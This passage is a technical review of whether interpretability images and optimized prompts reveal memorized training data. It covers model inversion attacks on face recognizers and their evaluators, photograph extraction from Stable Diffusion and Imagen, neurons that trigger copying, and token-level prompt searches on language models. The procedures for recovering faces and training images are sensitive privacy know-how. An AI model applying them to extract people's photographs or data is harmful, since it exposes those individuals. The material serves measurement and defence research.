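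The results also depend on the model and the wording of the question. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer for almost 80 percent of the matching pairs until the researchers removed references to identity from the question. With Gemini, the success rate varied more across three wordings of the same question (a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points) than across different choices of reference photographs (0.38 points).

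The second classifier can also underestimate how many reconstructed faces are recognizable. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) inverted models that answer questions about pictures in words. They trained one to name the people in FaceScrub, then searched for faces that made it produce a given name. More than 95 percent of the final images produced the right name. A conventional second classifier recognized the target in 37.62 percent of the images, a language model in 61.01 percent and people in 56.93 percent. The classifier's score was too low, and further from human judgement than the language model's. One possible reason is that the images were tuned to a very different kind of network, so fewer misleading features carried over to the classifier.

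### Scoring each training photograph

Both kinds of judge decide whether a result shows the right person, but neither can tell whether it reproduces a particular photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, distinguish label-level privacy, which concerns the person's general appearance, from sample-level privacy, which concerns the individual photograph. The distinction matters even more for diseases or dog breeds, where a typical image of the class reveals only what is already public.

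Their measure starts from the training photographs. For each reconstructed image, they find the closest training photograph, using a distance designed to reflect how people perceive similarity. That photograph counts as matched. If $d_i$ is the smallest distance recorded for photograph $i$, the score over all $N$ training photographs is

$$\mathrm{DDCS}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{matched}} \frac{1}{d_i + c}$$

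where the constant $c$ prevents very small distances from dominating. Unmatched photographs contribute zero. A second version uses the average distance instead of the smallest.

Suppose there are five training photographs, $c$ is 1, and a search returns an exact copy of the first photograph five times. Its score is 1/5, or 0.2, while a search that returns each photograph once scores 1. A second classifier would probably identify the person correctly in every image from both searches. Li and colleagues confirmed this with sets of real training photographs, where the second classifier's accuracy was close to 100 percent even when the set contained only a few photographs of each person.

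The researchers then inverted recognizers trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people. For one network, an established search method reached 97.67 percent accuracy according to the second classifier. Its coverage, the share of training photographs with a reconstruction nearby, was 0.32. A modified generator raised coverage to 0.39 and left accuracy unchanged. Most training photographs remained unmatched, especially those with complex features. Many searches also returned nearly the same face, so running more of them helped less and less.

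This is good evidence that a recognizable face can appear even when the same search can't recover most of the person's photographs. It is much weaker evidence that the matched photographs were stored, because every reconstruction has a closest training photograph, however distant, and the measure has no cut-off for what counts as a copy. The measure also counts only the closest photograph, so a reconstruction at distance 0.10 from one photograph and 0.11 from another matches only the first. Held-out photographs of the same people would provide the missing baseline.

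### Searches that stop too early

A search may also miss information that the network contains. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer tested networks trained with nine published or experimental defences, networks trained by other common methods, and an undefended one. They kept the networks and the generator fixed, but made the search's steps ten times as large and replaced the quantity being optimized with one of two alternatives.

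Success rates on FaceScrub rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59, except for a network deliberately trained to be easy to mislead, which is an experimental tool and not a practical defence. For the undefended network, the rate rose from 0.823 to 0.969. The largest increase, from 0.105 to 0.692, was for a defence called negative label smoothing, which makes a network overconfident and so weakens the gradients that the usual search follows. Even when that search failed, maps of the gradient showed the outlines of eyes, noses and mouths.

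Smith and colleagues also scored the same images with two versions of the second classifier. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which uses slightly altered pictures designed to mislead the network and tends to make it rely on features that people can see. The share of images assigned to the target changed greatly:

| Training of the inverted network | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
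|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.823 | 0.463 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.676 | 0.934 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 0.430 | 0.901 |

Each evaluator gave higher scores to images from networks trained the same way it was. Smith and colleagues conclude that the ordinary evaluator understates leakage from networks that rely on visible features. That is plausible, but an adversarially trained evaluator might also share errors with an adversarially trained target. They treat neither evaluator as the truth, and all their measures of success come from networks, so the table doesn't show which number is right.

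### How a score can be too high and too low

The two lines of work disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Let $r$ be the share of results that really show the target, $t$ the share of these that the evaluator accepts, and $f$ the share of the other results that it accepts. The reported rate is

$$R = r\,t + (1-r)\,f$$

Ho and colleagues mostly found a large $f$, which makes $R$ higher than $r$. Nguyen and colleagues found a case where $R$ was too low, which happens when $t$ is small and few wrong images pass. Smith and colleagues add that $r$ depends on the search, so a better search of the same network may find more.

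Suppose the usual search produces a true likeness in 30 percent of attempts and a better one would do so in 50 percent. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.90$, the reported rate for the usual search is 91.5 percent, far above the 30 percent it achieved, even though it missed likenesses that a better search would have found. With a stricter evaluator, for which $t = 0.60$ and $f = 0.05$, the reported rate is 21.5 percent, which is below the true rate of either search.

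The factors of 1.16 to 6.59 need the same scrutiny, because they come from the ordinary evaluator. A stronger search could raise $R$ by producing more likenesses or more images that mislead both networks. Smith and colleagues also used FaceNet, a separate face recognition network, to measure the distance between each result and real photographs of the target. For negative label smoothing, the distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, which is evidence that the likenesses improved. For the network with mild adversarial training, the success rate rose from 0.676 to 0.842, but none of the new searches reduced the distance, so at least some of that increase may not reflect a better likeness.

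### Checking an explanation with a second network

Anyone who validates a visualization with a second network faces the same problem. Agreement shows that the image contains something both networks respond to, but that could be a shared error if they trained on the same data for the same task. The evaluator's error rates have to be measured on optimized images that people have rated, because the rates measured on natural photographs were several times too low for both the second classifier and Gemini.

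It also helps to use an evaluator other than the explained network. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) reconstructs faces from embeddings and evaluates the results with two face recognition networks that did not produce the embeddings. A reconstruction counts as successful if its similarity to the real face exceeds a threshold set on validation data. This tests whether two pictures show the same face and doesn't require the evaluator and the explained network to have learned the same list of names. The threshold may still be too low for optimized images.

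An image that doesn't resemble the person is a failed attack, but it may still be a good explanation. If a recognizer identifies a stranger's face as the actor, its output for his name is responding to something in that face. If an independently trained network responds in the same way, both may have learned a pattern in the actor's photographs that people can't see. That pattern could be a concept in the sense used here, because many photographs may share it. It would still be a mistake to present the face as a picture of the actor.

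Acceptance by a second network can't show whether the first network stored a photograph, since a copy and a good likeness should both pass. Majhi and Bagchi's relabelling test, with each person's photographs split at random before training, suits that question better. Retraining can then check a single suspected photograph. If the recognizer stored the photograph of the actor squinting, retraining without it should remove the squint and the plaster from the result but not his face.

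## Image generators that copy their own training data

An explanation method that searches through a trained image generator can return a photograph the generator stored, which is little evidence about the network being explained. Newer methods search through Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 160 million captioned images, so they could return many more stored photographs than a search through the 2016 ImageNet generator.

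### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise) as the step $t$ rises. If $a_t = 0.81$, for example, the mixture contains 0.9 times the image and about 0.44 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and many times over predicts the noise and subtracts part of it. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding that influences every prediction.

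A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training error would produce nothing but copies. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive this from the training objective. For a finite training set, the best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

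Suppose the squared distance in this formula is smaller by 2 for one training image than for another. The closer image gets about three times the weight of the other at a high noise level, with $1-a_t = 0.9$, and about 22,000 times the weight at a low noise level, with $1-a_t = 0.1$. As the noise disappears, the average therefore turns into a single training image. A diffusion model can produce new images only because its network does not reach this optimum.

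### Extracting photographs from early models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces its training images. They found near-duplicates in the training set by comparing CLIP embeddings and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.

Different starting noise normally gives different pictures for the same caption, so near-identical pictures suggest a stored image. The researchers flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. This step requires no access to the training images. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training set and found 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15. They found a few more by eye among the 1,000 most suspicious pictures and give the total as 109, although their separate counts of 94 and 13 add up to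 107. That is about one copy per 3,200 captions, and the captions were chosen because they were likely to produce copies.

Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58 percent of the extracted images. Another 14 percent were logos and posters, and for these, agreement between samples is weaker evidence that the model stored the image.

The same procedure found that Imagen, a larger model from Google, copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 images that were unlike the rest of its training set. Each of the three occurred only once in the training data, so copying does not require duplication. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

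A second experiment used 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each model generated 65,536 pictures, for a total of about a million. Comparing these with the training set using the calibrated distance showed that the models had reproduced 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5 percent of the set.

The models also held information that ordinary sampling would not reveal. The researchers hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had models fill in each one 5,000 times. The best reconstructions were closer to the original if the model had trained on that picture. A search guided by the network being explained also steers the generator, so it might produce a stored image that random sampling rarely does.

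### What removing duplicates achieves

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The search had favoured duplicated images, so this doesn't show how often the model copies other images. A more direct test is to remove the duplicates and train again. Nasr and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, removing 5,275 of its 50,000 images as duplicates, and the number of copied images fell 23 percent, from 1,280 to 986.

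*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports a larger effect. It compares two small models that share the design of the earlier Stable Diffusion 2.1. One was trained on data without exact duplicates, and the other on data with near-duplicates also removed, using the copy-detection embedding SSCD with a cut-off of 0.5. The developers then tested for copying with the procedure of Nasr and colleagues, using 350,000 heavily duplicated examples and generating 500 images per prompt. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of suspected copies to a fifth.

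They did not measure this drop on Stable Diffusion 3. The count also includes every group of at least ten near-identical outputs, whether or not anyone matched them to a training image. The test used the most duplicated examples, where removing duplicates should help most, and this may partly explain why the drop was so much larger than on CIFAR-10.

The evidence on the finished Stable Diffusion 3 is limited. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested it with 500 prompts that make earlier versions copy. Only 39 gave outputs with an SSCD similarity above 0.3 to the original, which is a loose criterion. The new model evidently copies these images much less. The test could have missed other images it copies, because nobody chose the prompts by searching for copies in the new model.

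Developers now commonly remove near-duplicates, but the amount varies. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of 111.5 million images, excludes pairs with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.75, and its cleaning removed 8 percent of the images in total. For the image generator *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the developers removed about 20 percent. They sorted the images into 16,000 groups and looked for duplicates only within each group, so duplicates in different groups would remain. A claim that a generator was trained on deduplicated data therefore doesn't rule out copying.

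### When copying begins

Favero and colleagues showed earlier that models start copying later when they have more training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured both this delay and image quality in models with about 4 million weights, trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. The outputs became good after about 100,000 updates, whatever the number of faces, while copying began after roughly 300 updates per training face. With 1,000 faces, the model therefore makes good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 updates. With about 330 faces, there would be no such period.

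Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on every picture in their training sets at every update, so after the same number of updates, each model had trained on each of its pictures equally often. Models with more pictures still began copying later, so less frequent exposure to each picture can't be the only reason larger training sets delay copying.

A network four times as wide took about a quarter as long to produce good images and about a quarter as long to start copying. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports an even larger effect of width. Its widest model had memorized more than 95 percent of its training data after 4,000 passes, while a model one sixteenth as wide had memorized barely 10 percent after 100,000.

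The tendency of image generators to copy prototypical examples matters for explanations because a viewer could easily mistake a copy of a typical photograph for a likeness of the class. The classifiers in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, by contrast, mostly memorized unusual photographs, which would look odd as explanations of a class.

Gu and colleagues looked for the largest training set at which at least 90 percent of a model's outputs are copies. The limit was about 1,000 pictures for a standard model trained on CIFAR-10 for a long time, and about 5,000 for a model 2.5 times as wide. Adding layers increased copying only up to a point. When the pictures were reduced from 32 to 8 pixels per side, the standard model's limit rose to about 8,000.

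Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 outputs of a model trained on all 50,000 pictures, although Nasr and colleagues had extracted 1,280 pictures from models trained on half as many. The difference is partly because Gu and colleagues examined a much smaller sample of outputs. They also counted an output as a copy only if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest, a rule that misses copies of duplicated pictures.

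The most surprising result was that more than 65 percent of the outputs became copies when the 50,000 training pictures had random labels. Even a label unrelated to a picture's content can help the model tell training pictures apart. An unusual caption might work similarly in a text-to-image model, which would make copying depend heavily on the prompt.

Theoretical work suggests why a network's size affects whether it copies. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network must grow with the number of training images to reproduce them all, whereas a network of limited size can represent the underlying distribution. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) compare the training error of an ideal model that has learned the distribution with that of a model that has stored as many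 examples as it can hold. On artificial data, trained models began to copy close to the size at which storing examples gives the lower error. Nobody can yet use these results to calculate whether Stable Diffusion has stored a particular photograph.

### Neurons that trigger a copy

Experiments on Stable Diffusion also bear on whether a single unit can store one example. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied 500 prompts that make version 1.4 copy. Some prompts give verbatim copies, and others reproduce a template, such as a fixed layout in which details vary. The researchers searched for the responsible neurons in the layers through which the text embedding enters the network:

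1. They measured how strongly each neuron normally responds to prompts that don't cause copying.
2. For a memorized prompt, they switched off the neurons with the most unusual responses, adding more until different starting noise no longer led to nearly the same first denoising step.
3. They switched the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and kept on their list only those whose return brought the copying back.

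For 28 of the prompts with verbatim copies, the list contained one neuron. The median was 4 neurons for verbatim copies and 21 for templates, and about a third of the template prompts had lists of 50 or more. Switching off the listed neurons reduced the median SSCD similarity between verbatim copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80.

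A neuron on such a list can be linked to more than one image. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17 percent of the prompts that produced verbatim copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues also note that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

A later study by an overlapping team, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that the images were still in the model. The team switched off the neurons and then optimized the text embedding to bring back the original image. The altered model still reproduced 20 percent of the images in at least one of ten attempts with the original prompts, and 99 percent with embeddings optimized for 50 steps. Fifty steps almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorized, which took more than 500.

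They also ran 100 searches for a single memorized image, each starting from a random embedding, and all 100 ended in a copy of it. The embeddings they found were far apart and caused very different activations inside the network. This suggests that one neuron can be necessary for one prompt to produce the copy, but that the image itself is spread over much of the model.

Like *Finding NeMo*, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) attributes memorization to a small number of components. It reduces copying by suppressing part of their output. Switching off the neurons in *Finding NeMo* also made images generated from known prompts less similar to the training data, so this result does not settle the disagreement over whether memorization is localized. The test would be whether optimized embeddings can still recover the images after the suppression.

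### Explaining classifiers through Stable Diffusion

Some methods for explaining classifiers also optimize the inputs of Stable Diffusion. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the starting noise, along with a separate text embedding for each denoising step, until the generated image strongly activates a chosen neuron in the classifier. A vision-language model provides the starting prompt by listing the objects shown in the training photographs that activate the neuron most. In one example, the method generated images of a different kind of water for each of four neurons, and each neuron responded strongly only to its own kind.

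The method can also search for images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues used it to find that a CLIP-based classifier labels waffles as "waffle iron", and they confirmed the error on real waffle photographs from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. But the main text of their paper doesn't report a search for training photographs that the generated images might copy.

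*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes a prompt made of ordinary words. The language model BERT fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into an image, and the search adjusts an input to BERT until the image activates the classifier. A second language model then describes the images in a written report. Readable prompts make the method easier to inspect, but they do not prevent copying. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the name "Ann Graham Lotz" alone made Stable Diffusion reproduce a photograph of her almost exactly.

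Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether BERT or Stable Diffusion distorts the result. They started some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for a tiger class, and still found features of the right class. They also compared the reports with reports based on the classifier's real training images and found an average similarity of 0.90. Both tests concern the content of the explanation, so a copied photograph of a tiger would pass them. They report no test for copying in the main text.

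Another of their comparisons shows how much the generator can contribute. They generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and measured how often these activated the classifier's output. For classes with features that belong to the object itself, a prompt with only the class name scored 86.4 on average, and the optimized prompt scored 87.9. For classes with misleading features, such as a typical background, the scores were 43.1 and 63.0. In the first group, Stable Diffusion did almost as well with only the class name, so a convincing image of one of those classes is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned.

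### Controls for the generator

The simplest check is to generate several hundred images from the finished prompt or embedding, using new starting noise and leaving out the explained network, and count how many are nearly identical, as in the extraction study. Many matches suggest that the generator has stored the image. If the search also optimized the starting noise, the image may depend on that noise, so a lack of matches is weaker evidence against copying.

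A generator trained on different data from the classifier helps to locate the source of a copy, as in the MIT Places example from Nguyen and colleagues. With Stable Diffusion, however, the two data sets may overlap despite their different names, since a collection of web images may contain many of the photographs in a classifier's training set. One therefore has to search both sets for the suspected photograph and its near-duplicates.

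Running the search with two different generators is informative only if their training data differ too. Nasr and colleagues compared the 1,280 CIFAR-10 pictures copied by their diffusion models with 361 copied by a StyleGAN, a very different type of generator that produces an image in a single pass. The two sets shared 244 pictures, compared with about 10 expected by chance, so two generators that return the same photograph may both have stored it. The experiments with separate halves showed that even generators trained on separate photographs can agree, because their training sets have similar overall statistics.

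A third control runs the same search with an untrained copy of the explained network, which has the same design but random weights. If the search still returns the suspected photograph, the photograph must come from the generator or the starting point. There seem to be no published results from this control for searches inside a diffusion model.

The untrained network can't clear the generator, though. A generator may have stored thousands of photographs, and a lipstick unit may simply select the one that shows a lipstick. An untrained network would select something else, and the photograph would disappear from the results even though the generator supplied it. Retraining the explained network without the suspected photograph separates these cases. The following invented numbers show how many of 100 searches might return the photograph:

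| Network used in the search | Generator returns it regardless | Trained unit selects it | Unit depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all photographs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Untrained | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained without the photograph | 59 | 57 | 4 |

Only the last column is evidence that the explained network has stored something specific to that photograph. The retraining must also leave out the photograph's near-duplicates.

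## Prompts optimized to activate a feature in a language model

Activation maximization can also search for text that activates a unit in a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. The prior is then usually a language model too, often the same one being explained. If that model has memorized passages from its training data, the search can return one of them even without a separate generator.

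### Why text is harder to optimize

A search can't change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's brightness, because language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in some of the models discussed here and several times as many in others. Even with 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ possible 12-token prompts, far too many to try.

The model does turn each token into an embedding, and a search could adjust that gradually. But the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest real token can destroy most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore search over whole tokens. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, they maximize

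$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation, and $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy $C(t)$ penalizes unlikely text. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this fluency penalty, which serves the same purpose as the penalty on unnatural images in a search over pixels.

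The best value of $\lambda$ differs from unit to unit, so the search uses eight values at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement of a single token would raise the score, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a shortlisted one.
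4. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

The result is a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to gibberish with high ones.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. Its training data, a text collection called the Pile, are public. They ran the search 60 times on one neuron in layer 10, which turned out to respond to phrases that introduce examples. These are some of the prompts they found:

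| Relevant part of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 7.64 | 9.66 |

For comparison, 12-token pieces of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple", and combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase alone.

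The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below about 5, so a single run of the search could have produced a text that has nothing to do with examples. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts with the highest activations showed no clear pattern. They included list numbers, words such as "modules" and the word "depending".

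### Rare strings and fluent strings

The odd prompts are better evidence than the ordinary ones that the neuron learned a concept. If it had stored a single passage, it might respond to that passage and fragments of it, but we would have little reason to expect it to respond to a Spanish word and several misspellings as well. These strings share a meaning or function, and probably no single training text contains them all.

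This argument has limits. A rare string may still have appeared in the training data, since people do type "exmaple" on the web. A combination such as "i.e. for example" may also activate the neuron because it contains two triggers, each of which the neuron could have learned separately.

A high activation on a strange string does not by itself show that a direction represents a concept. Thompson and colleagues also maximized 50 random directions in each of seven layers, and without a limit on cross-entropy the search reached higher activations than any text in 100 million tokens of the Pile, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. The strings are evidence of a concept only if they have something recognizable in common, as the "example" prompts do.

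Fluent prompts are weaker evidence because the fluency penalty itself favours memorized text. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to measure both activation and fluency. Suppose the model has memorized a 12-token phrase. The first three tokens might each have a penalty of 6, and the other nine, now predictable, a penalty of 0.1 each. The average penalty is about 1.6, compared with 3.7 for ordinary text. With $\lambda = 1$, the memorized phrase would score higher than an ordinary one even if it activated the neuron 2 units less. A second language model could measure fluency instead, but it might have memorized the same phrases if it had trained on the same web pages.

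### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so newer studies mostly explain features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature and tends to respond to one recognizable pattern. In the terms used for image networks, a feature is a direction-type unit.

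*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared four search methods on 486 such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One was EPO, the method of Thompson and colleagues. Another, GCG, makes the same kind of token swaps without a fluency penalty. A third, BEAST, uses no gradients and builds a prompt by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

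The paper's own method, ADAPT, combines these ideas. It starts with prompts built from likely tokens, then improves them with two kinds of swap, one guided by the gradient and the other by the model's predictions. It also keeps three groups of prompts apart so that they don't all converge on the same text. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the features, EPO on 78.6 percent, and BEAST on 84.0 percent.

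They also investigated why the older methods fail. Swaps that the gradient ranked highly were only slightly more likely to be improvements than lower-ranked swaps, though they included a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Chance also affected the results. When GCG started several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from real text. A weak result from one search is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no clear pattern.

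Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then judged prompts for 60 features, most of them difficult. For each feature, they saw a description, the real texts that activate it most, and one prompt from each of three methods, in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real texts). ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's. For GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645.

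The scale is less suited to detecting copies. A prompt copied word for word from one of the real texts would score 5, while one that shows the pattern in another language would score only 4, even though it is better evidence that the feature represents a concept.

On 50 mostly difficult features, GCG reached lower activations as the fluency penalty increased, and a moderate penalty did not make the prompts easier to interpret. Leaving out the penalty therefore loses little and removes one source of bias toward memorized text. Sources of this bias remain in ADAPT, which applies a penalty late in the search and takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions. A language model also reproduces memorized passages by continuing a text with likely tokens.

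ADAPT can also search for text that activates two features at once. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet first unveiled", presumably after Tony Stark, a character in the films. A search for an unusual pair of features is less likely to return a stored passage, since few passages will contain both patterns.

### Stronger than the known examples

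*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. It counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of text written by people. EPO's prompts activated the feature more than the strongest known example from a training corpus in 95.1 percent of cases. Prompts written by GPT-4o, which had seen those examples and a description of the feature, did so in 17.3 percent.

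Some of the optimized prompts corrected a misleading impression of a feature. The real examples that most strongly activated one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts that named famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature had an inaccurate automatically generated description, and the optimized prompts showed that it responds mostly to the number 1. The collected examples did not make either fact clear, so copying one of them could not have revealed it.

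EPO beat GCG on 92.4 percent of features in *ContextBench* but on only 36.8 percent in *ADAPT*. The main reason for the difference is probably *ContextBench*'s limit on cross-entropy, which excludes most of GCG's prompts. *ADAPT* sets no such limit, and it also lets GCG optimize six independent prompts and keep the best one.

The lower limit of 3 could remove copied passages along with repetitions. Graham and colleagues explain that very low values often indicate a repeated word, but a memorized passage can also have a very low value. A low number of copies among the remaining prompts would therefore not mean that the search rarely finds them.

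They also developed two variants of EPO that use a second language model. One regularly uses GPT-4o to write new versions of the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses LLaDA to rewrite most of the rest. GPT-4o and LLaDA have the same role here as the image generator in earlier sections, so a memorized sentence around one strongly activating word may come from their training data.

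### Searching the training data for a match

A text that activates a feature more strongly than any known example may still be in the training data. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts for the "example" neuron with the strongest examples from only 500 million of the Pile's roughly 300 billion tokens.

Checking the rest requires an index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the open language model OLMo's training data for text matching the model's output, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. If a phrase doesn't occur, the longest match to its beginning is in one of the two entries next to where it would be. The system can therefore find all the longest matches with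 one lookup for each token of the output.

*OLMoTrace* then keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the result with a short biography of Celine Dion. The matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". These phrases may come from different training documents, so the matches do not show that the model copied the biography.

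Liu and colleagues designed the display for long answers. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, so a 12-token prompt would get only one, and no match can continue past a full stop. Optimized prompts often contain stray punctuation, so an auditor should query the index directly.

Short matches with training data also need a baseline. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had Pythia-6.9B continue 800 prompts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They selected six-token runs in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9, then searched for them in the Pile. Only 41 percent of the 4,701 runs occurred there, ranging from 25 percent for nuclear physics to 67 percent for drugs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the index used a different tokenizer from the model and could have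 missed some matches.

A model can therefore be very confident about a phrase that does not appear in its training data in that exact form. Many of the phrases that do appear are too common to identify a source. Only about 20 percent of all runs matched between 1 and 49 places in the Pile. To judge a match for an optimized prompt, one could cut text written after the model's training into pieces of the same length and measure how often they match in the same search.

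Exact search can also miss a copy with small changes. The algorithms that optimize prompts replace one token at a time, so they might produce a stored passage with one token altered. If the sixth of 12 tokens is altered, the longest exact matches are five and six tokens long and look like ordinary phrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem when *OLMoTrace* was used to trace program code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupted the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, *OLMoTrace* ranked the true source first much less often than a method designed for such changes.

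Identifying near matches requires a measure of similarity. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) describe several in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. One is edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Another is BLEU, the overlap score mentioned earlier. In one study they review, counting outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorized could double the amount of memorization found. They also note that very short outputs may not count as memorized and that researchers most often use passages of 50 tokens. Most optimized prompts are much shorter, at 12 tokens.

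No published study appears to have searched a training corpus for copies of prompts optimized to activate a feature. The closest work concerns prompts optimized to make a model produce a particular continuation. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) optimized 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, and most pairs of neighbouring tokens in them never occur in the Pile. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimized prompts for Pythia-1.4B use tokens that are rarer in the Pile than the tokens in natural prompts.

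A prompt that contains a pair of tokens missing from the Pile can't be an exact copy of anything in it. But neither of these searches rewarded fluent text, so the results are weak evidence about EPO's fluent prompts, which are more likely to be copies. Researchers could check fluent prompts against the training data of Pythia and OLMo, but not that of Gemma 2 or Llama, the models in *ADAPT* and *ContextBench*, because their developers have not published it.

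Even a long, unusual match would not prove that the passage caused the model to produce or respond to the text. Liu and colleagues give this warning about their own system. Testing for causation requires retraining the model or estimating the passage's effect with a method such as influence functions.

### Memorization as compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a test that uses prompt optimization to find out whether a model has memorized a text. They look for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model output exactly the text $y$, and compute

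$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{\text{number of tokens in } x^*}$$

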